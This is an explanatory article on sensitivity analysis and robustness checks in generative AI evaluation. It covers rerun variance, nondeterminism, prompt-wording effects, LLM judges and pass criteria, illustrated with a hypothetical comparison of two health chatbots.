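# Robustness checks and sensitivity analysis in evaluating generative AI systems

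## What a sensitivity analysis is and what it tests in an AI evaluation

To evaluate a chatbot or other generative AI system, an evaluator gives it questions or tasks, grades the replies, combines the grades into a score and draws a conclusion, for instance that one system is more accurate than another. At nearly every step, a competent evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently. A sensitivity analysis, or robustness check, repeats the evaluation or its analysis with one or more of these choices changed, to see whether the conclusion still holds. The practice predates chatbots, and economists and medical researchers also use it. Statisticians who work on clinical trials have defined it with particular care, and most of their definitions also apply to AI.

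A hypothetical study makes the idea concrete. A health service wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, answers patients' questions more accurately, and it puts the same 200 health questions to both. A is right on 168 of them (84%) and B on 156 (78%). Because both chatbots face the same questions, the results pair up:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 146 | 22 | 168 |
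| A wrong | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

A's lead comes entirely from the 32 questions that only one chatbot answered correctly. A got 22 of these and B got 10, a difference of 12 questions, or 6 percentage points. The standard error of this paired difference is √(22 + 10 − 12²/200) / 200, or about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 11.5 points (6 ± 1.96 standard errors). So A seems to be better, but the margin could be trivial or large. This comparison is the study's primary analysis, the one that supports its main conclusion.

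### From replies to a conclusion

The 6 points depend both on the two chatbots and on at least seven decisions that the health service could reasonably have made differently.

| Step | The study's choice | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 questions from one collection | Another 200 from the same collection |
| Prompt | One fixed instruction before each question | The same instruction in other words |
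| Model settings | The developers' defaults | A setting with less randomness |
| Replies | Unreadable replies count as wrong | Unreadable replies drop out |
| Grading | One LLM judge (a language model that grades replies) | Another judge model, or a doctor |
| Summary score | Share correct, one reply per question | Share correct, averaged over several replies |
| Statistical test | Interval from a formula | Interval from resampling the questions |

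Most of these decisions belong to what NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) calls the evaluation protocol: which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the models and how to score the output. (NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement with ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.)

The choice between alternatives matters because they often give different answers. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 openly available models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which differed only in the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the way of reading off the model's answer. An honest evaluator might use any of these set-ups. The model gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the set-up. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, although two of those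 four came first only once, one by a single question and the other by three.

Choices made after the models have produced their output can also change a result. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, reanalyzed an evaluation that ranked eight model variants by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing, and switching between two equally reasonable rules for merging the rounds changed four of the eight rows in the table and shifted the headline figure by 7 percentage points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the grading step by comparing two wordings of the same instruction to an LLM judge, using ten questions and two judges. The preferred reply changed in 5 of the 20 cases. The 25% is a rough figure because 20 cases is very few, but it is enough to show that a sensitivity analysis should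 test the wording of the judge's instruction. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), where software could not read some of the replies, the analysis was run once with those replies scored as unsafe and once without them.

### The definition, and the question behind it

Thabane, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2013), in *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials*, describe sensitivity analysis as asking whether a result would change under different choices, for example another definition of the outcome, another way of handling missing data, or another statistical model. If the conclusions stay similar, they call the result robust. They found that of 135 articles with statistical analyses in the January 2012 issues of ten major medical and health-economics journals, only 36 reported a sensitivity analysis.

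Drug regulators use a narrower definition. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American text of an international guideline, begins with the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Researchers fix the estimand first, then choose a method for estimating it, then write down the assumptions it needs. A sensitivity analysis keeps the same estimand and tests what happens when those assumptions fail or the data have limitations. Other analyses, which researchers run to understand the data more fully, are called supplementary analyses, and the guideline generally gives them lower priority.

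Trial statisticians also use the term "secondary analysis", but in different senses. Thabane and colleagues mostly mean an analysis of secondary outcomes. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) uses the term for an analysis that answers a different question from the primary analysis. The second sense is more useful here because it clarifies how to interpret a disagreement with the primary result. Such a secondary analysis can disagree without anything being wrong, whereas a sensitivity analysis that disagrees casts some doubt on the primary result.

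In the hypothetical study, the estimand might be the difference between the shares of health questions of this kind that A and B answer correctly when a patient asks each question in ordinary wording and under ordinary settings. Rewording the prompt is then a fair sensitivity analysis, because many wordings are ordinary and the study happened to use one. If the health service had instead written the exact instruction that its app will use, and asked only about that app, a reworded prompt would test a product that nobody plans to offer.

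The guideline's treatment of incomplete data also applies well to chatbots. If a patient stops taking the drug but stays in the trial, the estimand must account for that, whereas a patient who leaves the trial altogether creates missing data. Both situations occur in chatbot evaluations. When A declines to answer a question about overdoses, the refusal is part of A's behaviour, and the evaluator has to decide what the study is meant to find out about it. When a reply is lost to a server fault, a measurement the evaluator meant to collect is missing. A sensitivity analysis can help with these lost replies by counting them as wrong, then as right, and checking how far the lead moves.

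A trial's sensitivity analyses usually rework existing data, because the patients can't go back to the start and be treated again. An evaluator can quickly put the 200 questions to both chatbots again with a new instruction, so in AI evaluation the term covers repeating the measurement as well as the analysis. For both, the guideline's advice is to take a structured approach rather than change everything at once, because when an analysis differs from the primary one in several ways, it is hard to tell which change was responsible for a different result.

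### Other things called robustness

Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that "robustness" covers many different notions, and that people who don't separate them use arguments for one notion to support another, where the arguments may not apply. In sensitivity analysis, a finding is robust if the inference is insensitive to alternative specifications, where a specification is one complete set of choices from prompt to statistical test.

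In AI, "robustness" more often describes a system. NIST, the American standards institute, uses an international definition of robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A chatbot is robust in this sense if its advice stays sound when patients misspell the names of their drugs. Engineers also use the word for resistance to attacks, such as text written to make a chatbot misbehave. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page on that law, similarly lists resilience to errors and faults apart from protection against cyberattacks.

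Sensitivity analysis tests whether an evaluation's conclusions are robust, whatever they are about. The robustness of the system itself, such as its consistency or resistance to attack, is a separate property that the evaluation may set out to measure. Suppose that chatbot B's advice gets much worse whenever a drug name contains a typing error, and that this result holds under every prompt, with every judge and in every statistical test. The finding that B is fragile is then robust. Conversely, both chatbots may perform consistently across many kinds of input, while A's lead over B disappears when another judge grades the replies.

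### Which checks are worth running

It is easy to change something and run the numbers again. Morris and colleagues would allow the result to count as a sensitivity analysis only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the check address the same question as the primary analysis?
2. Could it lead to a different conclusion?
3. If it did, would there be genuine doubt about which analysis to believe?

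Trials often compare an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, with a per-protocol analysis, which leaves out patients who broke the trial's rules. Thabane and colleagues treat this comparison as a sensitivity analysis. They describe a trial of an online programme to reduce risky drinking among students, in which the full analysis of 2,336 participants found no significant effect but an analysis of 408 suggested a small benefit. They think this inconsistency might lower a reader's confidence in the results. Morris and colleagues reject such comparisons as sensitivity analyses because the effect on everyone offered an intervention and the effect on those who comply are answers to different questions, so a difference between them should not reduce confidence in either.

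Morris and colleagues have the stronger argument, as chatbot refusals show. Suppose that 12 of A's 32 failures were refusals. A was right on 168 questions, which is 84% of all 200 and 89% of the 188 it agreed to answer. A health service that fears leaving patients without help should look at the 84%, while one that fears false advice will care more about the 89%. Neither percentage casts doubt on the other, so a report would be wrong to present the gap between them as a failed robustness check.

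Accuracy on a set of test questions can also mean two things. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test contains only some of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out. These two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different quantities. In the hypothetical study, the interval of 0.5 to 11.5 points is for generalized accuracy, since it treats the 200 questions as a sample. On those 200 questions alone, if the replies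 never varied between runs, A's lead would be exactly 6 points, with no interval.

**A check that can fail.** Suppose that the health service worries that easy questions are distorting its comparison. It drops the 146 questions that both chatbots answered correctly, looks at the remaining 54, and finds A still ahead. This check can't test who leads, because A was ahead by 22 to 10 on the questions that only one chatbot answered correctly, and all of those remain. (A's lead even grows in percentage terms, from 6 points to 22.) Morris and colleagues call checks with a fixed outcome dangerous, because they "falsely reassure us about the robustness of results". They give the example of a trial with missing measurements, in which the researchers analyse the complete cases, then fill in the gaps and get almost the same result. Because the method for filling the gaps shares all the assumptions of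 the first analysis, the agreement is not evidence that the result is robust.

These checks also appear in AI research, sometimes in careful work. Sarkar tested how many repeated runs a measurement needs before its average settles, by comparing the average of the first few runs with the average of all of them. Every case passes eventually, because the two averages are identical once "the first few" includes every run. 48 of the 98 cases passed for this reason. Parupudi compared models that were neighbours in a ranking, using only the questions on which each model was always right or always wrong across all 26 set-ups, to see whether the two models tied. A confidence interval around the difference contained zero for all 11 pairs. For nine of them this was guaranteed, because any disagreements within a pair all went in the same direction, which fixed one end of the interval at zero. Parupudi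 noticed the problem and bases the claim on the raw counts instead, with five pairs answering identically and four differing on one question. The counts also call for some caution, because two models can differ on such a question only if one is right in all 26 set-ups and the other is wrong in all 26, which is unlikely for neighbours in a ranking.

Morris and colleagues suggest catching these cases at the planning stage by trying to invent data on which the primary analysis and the check disagree. With the easy questions above, a few minutes of trying would have shown that no set of replies can change the leader.

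A check that addresses the right question and is able to fail is still worth running only if there is **genuine doubt** about whether to believe it or the primary analysis. Suppose the alternative grader simply searches each reply for the name of the right drug. When the right answer is ibuprofen, it will award a point for "on no account take ibuprofen". If this grader contradicted the primary analysis, the sensible reaction would be to ignore it, so there is no reason to run it. There is genuine doubt when two judge models agree equally well with doctors, or when two doctors read an ambiguous question differently.

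In practice, researchers can disagree about which set-ups belong in a sensitivity analysis. Two of Parupudi's 26 set-ups use likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the highest, ignoring the text the model writes. This method is the default in widely used evaluation software, but it changes the ranking considerably. The reference set-up ranks gemma4-31b first, while these two rank it ninth and tenth, and mixtral-8x7b climbs from eleventh into the top two. Parupudi concedes that a reader who thinks the method illegitimate for chat models would drop both set-ups and see a smaller effect. Whether to drop them depends on the estimand. Patients read what a chatbot writes, so the health service should always score the written answer, and there is no genuine doubt about which method to use. A researcher who wants to know what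 a model has learned, whether or not it expresses it well, has more reason to hesitate before dropping them. Even without these two set-ups, the winner depends on the set-up. Of the other 24, gemma4-31b wins only 16 and qwen3-14b wins 8, including all six that label the options with digits.

Morris and colleagues allow an exception when the preferred analysis is impractical. Chatbot evaluators face this problem constantly. Doctors would probably judge all 400 replies better than an LLM would, but they are expensive. NAAIMES recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which at least shows how much the automated scores differ from the more credible human ones.

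### When a finding passes

A check that meets all these conditions will still nearly always give a slightly different result from the original analysis, so someone has to decide whether the finding held. A pass criterion is a rule for making that decision. Thabane and colleagues note that such assessments are usually based on the size of the estimate, its direction or its statistical significance.

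The most lenient criterion is that the direction stays the same. The finding passes if A still leads, even if its lead has shrunk from 6 points to half a point. That may be enough if the health service must pick one of the two and they cost the same. With more than two systems, the natural extension is to require the same ranking, but this is very strict because neighbours in a ranking are often nearly tied. Sarkar redrew the sample of prompts many times and re-ranked the eight models each time. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the redraws. The top two each kept their places in 68%, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. Requiring an identical ranking would make the whole study count as fragile, even though the claim about the worst model was very secure. It is better to require stability only in the part of the ranking that the conclusion depends on.

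Statistical significance is the worst of these criteria, although it looks the most rigorous. Suppose the health service checks its result on 150 of the 200 questions, and A alone is right on 16 and B alone on 7. The lead is still 6 points, but with fewer questions the interval widens to between −0.2 and 12.2. Because the interval now includes zero, the result is no longer significant, even though only the amount of data has changed. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Meta‐Analysis*, a tutorial on pooling the results of several studies, Aung, Jurak and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that excluding studies makes estimates less precise and may make results appear significantly different when the difference is only chance. The criterion can also be too lenient. If another judge put A ahead by 15 points, both analyses would be significant and the check would pass, although the two leads have very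 different implications for a reader deciding how much extra to pay for A.

Setting a margin for acceptable change avoids most of this. Aung and colleagues recommend judging a sensitivity analysis against the minimally important difference, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If differences under 3 points don't matter to the health service, it can require that A stay ahead and that the lead change by less than 3. A lead of 4 points then passes and a lead of 2 fails. A lead of 10 also fails, which is right if the conclusion is about how much better A is, but too strict if it is only about which chatbot to choose. The margin must also be wider than the change from rerunning the same set-up, or the finding may fail by chance. Ideally the evaluator decides all of this before seeing the results.

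A sensitivity analysis can also find how much would have to change before the conclusion no longer held, which the FDA guideline calls tipping point analysis. If a stricter judge marked A wrong on two of the 22 questions that only A got right, A's lead would be 5 points with an interval from −0.3 to 10.3, which is no longer statistically significant. Twelve such changes would eliminate the lead. The result therefore looks fragile if the criterion is statistical significance and fairly robust if it is whether A leads at all, so readers need to know which criterion the study used.

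When a sensitivity analysis disagrees with the primary analysis, Thabane and colleagues insist that researchers should not use it to choose a new conclusion, but should keep the primary one and report how uncertain it is. Researchers should also be cautious when a result passes many checks. The philosopher William Wimsatt, quoted by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, used the term "illusory robustness" for what arises when people assume without good evidence that their checks are independent of one another. For example, if the answer key for the 200 questions contains errors that favour A, five different judges marking against that key will all put A ahead, and the fifth judge's result will add very little to the first's.

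## Rerunning the evaluation unchanged

Before changing the prompt or the grader, an evaluator should rerun the evaluation unchanged. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, rewording the judge's instruction altered 5 of 20 verdicts. The wording hardly matters if repeating the original instruction would have altered 4 of them anyway, but it matters a lot if repeating it would have altered none. The rerun disagreement is the share of outcomes that change when an evaluator runs the same set-up again, and every other sensitivity analysis needs it as a baseline.

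The variation can be large. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 attempted the same programming contests three times, and its average ratings on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, were 1832, 1503 and 1483. Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 29 points of each other. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a system built on GPT-4o-mini, with 1,540 questions each, differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. Because the variation differs so much, evaluators can't assume that their own runs will vary as much as those in another study.

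### Where the variation comes from

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Once two runs differ by a single token, the later tokens depend on different preceding text, so a long chain of reasoning can end in a different answer.

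Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

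The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A provider's server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is.

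These errors are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 questions, and 1 point on a test with 500. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

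Thinking Machines also wrote software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then came out identical. With this software, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. People who use a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's servers) usually can't choose this software, and sometimes they can't choose temperature zero either. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested language models as graders of students' programming work, and the GPT-5 models it used required a temperature of at least 1. When gpt-5-mini graded the same 23 students five times, one student's score varied by 6.5 points. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge can isolate the variation due to grading by saving the chatbots' replies and rerunning only the judge.

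Providers also change their systems. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a model ID fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but updates to the surrounding infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Bugs can also change behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025, and says the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation.

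In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes from outside. They sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the team looked for lasting shifts in the average and found 37 likely changes affecting 29 of the models. The method doesn't show whether the model or the hardware changed, but either could distort a comparison between an original prompt run in March and a reworded one run in May. Alternating between the prompts on the same days exposes both to the same updates.

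### More runs or more questions?

Rerunning the same questions reveals nothing about how the score would change with other questions. The two kinds of variation combine in a simple formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out for AI evaluations. Suppose that a chatbot has a probability *p* of answering a given question correctly, and that *p* differs between questions. Let *B* be the variance of *p* between questions and *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance between runs on a single question. With *n* questions and *R* runs of each, the mean score has

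variance = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *n*

Adding runs reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both. If the evaluator cares only about these particular questions, *B* drops out and the variance is *W*/(*nR*).

To see what this means for chatbot A in the hypothetical health study, suppose that it always answers 70% of questions correctly, always fails on 10%, and has a 70% chance of being right on each of the other 20%. Its expected score is 84%, *W* is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.042, and *B* is 0.0924. For A's lead over B, the formula needs the variance between questions of the difference in their probabilities, plus the sum of their two *W*s. Suppose these are 0.0564 and 0.1, which fits the standard error of 2.8 points in the original study. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

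| Design | A's score, questions of this kind | A's score, these questions only | A's lead, questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 200 questions, 5 runs | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | 2.1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Five runs of 200 questions and one run of 1,000 both need 1,000 replies from each chatbot, but the 800 extra questions make the estimate of A's general accuracy much more precise. The health service cannot get the standard error of that estimate below 2 points by rerunning the same 200 questions, no matter how many times it does so. Reruns help more with estimating one chatbot's lead over the other. If both chatbots tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the variation due to question difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted, but their run-to-run variation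 adds up.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each at a low temperature. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five, so there was little variation for reruns to average away. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval around a score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

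Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reached a more favourable view of reruns by studying differences between models. Wang compared models on the same questions, using more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests, and measured the variation between runs (prediction noise) and between questions (data noise). Prediction noise was larger for most pairs. On the 500-question mathematics test MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a lead for a model that gets half the questions right must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, 8 points if it accounts for this, and only 2 to 4 points if it also averages over many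 runs.

Zhou and colleagues mostly asked how precisely reruns can measure one model's score, while Wang asked how well reruns can separate two models, so both can be right. The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore gain nothing. Miller had warned of this with a theoretical example. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, so the total for a single run is 1/4. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and those below it become 0, so *W* disappears but *B* rises to 1/4. The total is the same, but reruns can't reduce any of it.

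Zhou and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs as √(*W*/*B* × the cost of a new question ÷ the cost of a reply). If a question with a doctor-checked answer costs as much as 100 replies, about seven runs are best for measuring A's score. If questions are free, it is best to ask as many as possible once each. In practice, small tests tend to get more runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times and a test of more than 12,000 questions once.

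However many runs there are, an evaluator must not count repeated answers as new questions. A chatbot that never varied would give the same 200 answers ten times, and treating these as 2,000 independent results would make the interval much too narrow. (Clustered standard errors, which belong to the statistical analysis, avoid this mistake.)

### Comparing a change with a rerun

Suppose the health service reruns chatbot A with the same prompt, then once with each of two rewordings, and compares each new run with the original, in which A scored 84%.

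| | Same prompt again | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong now | 9 | 12 | 27 |
| Wrong before, right now | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Outcomes changed | 17 (8.5%) | 20 (10%) | 36 (18%) |
| New score | 83.5% | 82% | 75% |

Reporting that rewording 1 "changed 10% of the outcomes" would be true but misleading, since 8.5% changed with no rewording. The changes in score also need to be compared with the variation between reruns. If each of the 17 changes in the rerun was equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √17, or about 4 questions, which is 2 points. Reruns will therefore often move the score by 2 points and seldom by more than 4. The 2-point fall under rewording 1 could easily be chance, but the 9-point fall under rewording 2 is unlikely to be. To find out whether rewording 1 has a small effect on these questions, the health service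 could run the original prompt and rewording 1 five times each. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averages would then be about 0.9 points, small enough to detect a real 2-point effect.

The rerun disagreement also gives an estimate of *W*. Two runs disagree on a question with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *W* is half the average disagreement, here 0.0425. This estimate is much more reliable than the common shortcut of taking the standard deviation of a few overall scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the shortcut's variance estimates were about 500 times as variable as estimates from the individual questions.

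*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well language models operate particle-physics software, had ten models repeat its tests five times. Of 280 combinations of model and task, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once. Many of these changes cancelled out, and a model's average score had a typical standard deviation of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved by much more than that when models used a structured interface instead of the software's own syntax, so rerun variation can't explain the improvement. But the variation was too large to support ranking models that were only one or two tasks apart.

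The health service's 3-point margin for changes in A's lead over B is too narrow for single runs. With the values assumed above, the change in the lead between two identical runs has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so a check that changed nothing would fail more than one time in three. If the health service averaged five runs on each side of the comparison, such a check would fail only about 4% of the time.

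### Thresholds set without a baseline

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to study whether a model could judge from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. The judging model first had to pass stability tests with thresholds fixed in advance. It failed two of these tests, in two separate attempts, so they never ran the study.

The first failure was on arithmetic problems with four candidate solutions each. At temperature zero, the judge gave each solution a probability of being correct, and Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements. They required the original and repeated rankings of the four solutions to have a median correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The median was 0.40, even though the probabilities typically moved by less than 0.01. The rankings were unstable because many of the probabilities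 were nearly tied. In about 84% of the problems the four solutions were all right or all wrong, and the smallest gap between two probabilities was typically around 3 in 10 billion. The test never passed in simulations with up to 748,000 calls to the judge, so more sampling would not have helped.

In the second attempt, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests byte for byte at least 24 hours later and required 99% of the full rankings to match, but only 78 did. The judge's first choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings agreed, so a researcher who picked the measure afterwards could have called the judge nearly stable. Zhu and Zhang kept to the measure they had fixed in advance. That measure is very strict because swapping the eighth and ninth solutions counts as a failure. The 95% agreement on first choice is more relevant to someone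 who only needs the winner.

Follow-up tests ruled out overnight updates as the main explanation. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Four providers' models had same-day medians between 74% and 88%. One of these providers, DeepSeek, returns a code identifying the system's configuration, and agreement was only 88% even when this code stayed the same. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server with software designed to remove the effect of batch size. Among properly formed replies, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. This remedy worked perfectly on Thinking Machines' single prompt, but the lower agreement here shows that it needs testing on each new system.

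Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their own choice of problems created the near-ties, so a judge comparing clearly different replies may be much steadier. Their more general lesson is about the order of work. Their checklist asks evaluators to run a pilot before fixing the protocol, and to report:

1. how much the measurement changes when the same request goes in again;
2. how far apart the things being compared are, and how often they tie;
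3. what share of the comparisons are too close for the instrument to resolve, and the rule for excluding them;
4. for any test of stability over time, how well runs made close together agree.

They then recommend simulating each pass criterion to check that a sound instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, some 2% of what they spent, would have shown that both thresholds were unreachable. It could also have helped them find a design that worked. In a simulation based on the disagreement they later measured, combining five rankings into one raised agreement between repeats to 98%, and combining nine raised it to 99.9%, enough to meet the threshold that single rankings had missed.

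## Changing the prompts and the model settings

Once evaluators know how much the results vary when nothing is changed, they then change something on purpose, usually starting with the prompt.

### Building a prompt check

The evaluator first needs several prompts with the same meaning. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues) uses 13 versions of an instruction that the researchers wrote and checked, while *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses paraphrases generated by GPT-4o. Generated paraphrases take little effort to produce, but they are probably tidier than what real users type.

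Someone then has to check that the changed prompt still means the same thing. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They had a language model check 100 examples of each kind of change on each test, and three experts also labelled 35 examples of each of the riskiest kinds, such as deleted words. The crucial information was still there in 99.8% of cases. This check would catch a missing drug name but could miss a change in the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter rule that all variants must share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

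Every system then answers the same questions under every variant. Suppose the health service tries ten wordings and runs each one once. Wording 1 is the original, and wordings 2 and 3 are the two rewordings it has already tried on A.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (% right) | 84 | 82 | 75 | 83 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 83 |
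| B (% right) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 80 | 76 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Across the ten wordings, A averages 82.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and B averages 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A's lead averages 4.4 points, and A scores higher than B under nine of the ten wordings.

Some of this spread is run-to-run variation. With the values assumed earlier, repeating the same prompt would give A's score a standard deviation of 1.4 points and B's 1.7, so there is no sign that wording affects B. Wording does seem to affect A, but only because of wording 3. Across the other wordings, A's standard deviation falls to 1.2. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) includes this comparison in its design, with 30 prompt variants for each question and, separately, ten repeats of one prompt with different random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random choices).

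The range from lowest to highest score is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of prompts. Even if wording had no effect on A's scores, ten runs would typically span about 4.5 points and a hundred about 7. A study with a hundred prompts will therefore tend to report a wider range than a study with ten, whichever models they test.

### Typical, best and worst prompts

Which summary to use depends on who will write the prompts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest the median prompt for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for users who know nothing about prompting. In the table, A scores higher on average and on each chatbot's best wording (85 to 80), but B scores higher on each chatbot's worst wording (76 to 75).

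If its app will always send the same instruction, the health service can find the best wording for each chatbot and compare the chatbots using those wordings. It should choose the wording on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another, since the highest of ten scores is partly luck. The lowest score is partly bad luck, so the service should also rerun the worst wording before anyone relies on its score.

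All these summaries miss answers that change while the score stays the same. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, therefore report a consistency rate, the average share, across questions, of prompt pairs that lead to the same answer, whether right or wrong. For classification tasks, Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define a similar measure of sensitivity that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so an evaluator could use it on patient messages that no doctor has labelled.

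### When a new prompt asks a different question

Suppose wording 3 tells the chatbot to answer in one sentence. Similarly, one of the ten prompts used by Nalbandyan and colleagues told the model to reply with only a single letter, and all nine models did much worse with it on both multiple-choice tests. The researchers left this prompt out of the rest of the analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect of wording. Dropping a prompt after seeing its results is normally suspect, but this one can be excluded whatever its results, because it changes the task by leaving the model no room to work through the problem in its reply. The rule in *Hidden Measurement Error* would have excluded it from the start.

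Whether two prompts are equivalent can also depend on the model. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave almost the same single-letter instruction to eight reasoning models, which reason in a separate phase before they reply. On 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, DeepSeek-R1 answered 97.7% correctly with a minimal prompt and 97.9% with the single-letter instruction. The instruction restricted only the reply, which came after the model had finished reasoning.

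Researchers disagree about how far a variant may depart from the original prompt. Habba and colleagues accept any two prompts designed to convey the same meaning. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which concerns models used as graders, allows only typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a prompt with fully paraphrased sentences as a new measuring instrument. The wider definition suits the health service because patients paraphrase whole sentences, but the narrower one is more reasonable for a grader's instruction, which only the evaluator writes.

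### From formatting to thousands of variants

Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details in the prompts, such as spacing and separators, and the accuracy of some open models differed by as much as 76 points, according to Maia Polo and colleagues. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tried many more prompts, over 200 for some tasks. They found that model rankings under different prompts were only weakly or moderately correlated, so they proposed averaging over many prompts.

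Habba and colleagues varied five features of the prompt together: the answer options' labels, separators and order, the phrasing of the instruction, and whether worked examples came first. The combinations give over 6,500 versions of each question. With 7,800 questions and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they collected more than 250 million replies. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model OLMo's scores ranged from 1% to 99%.

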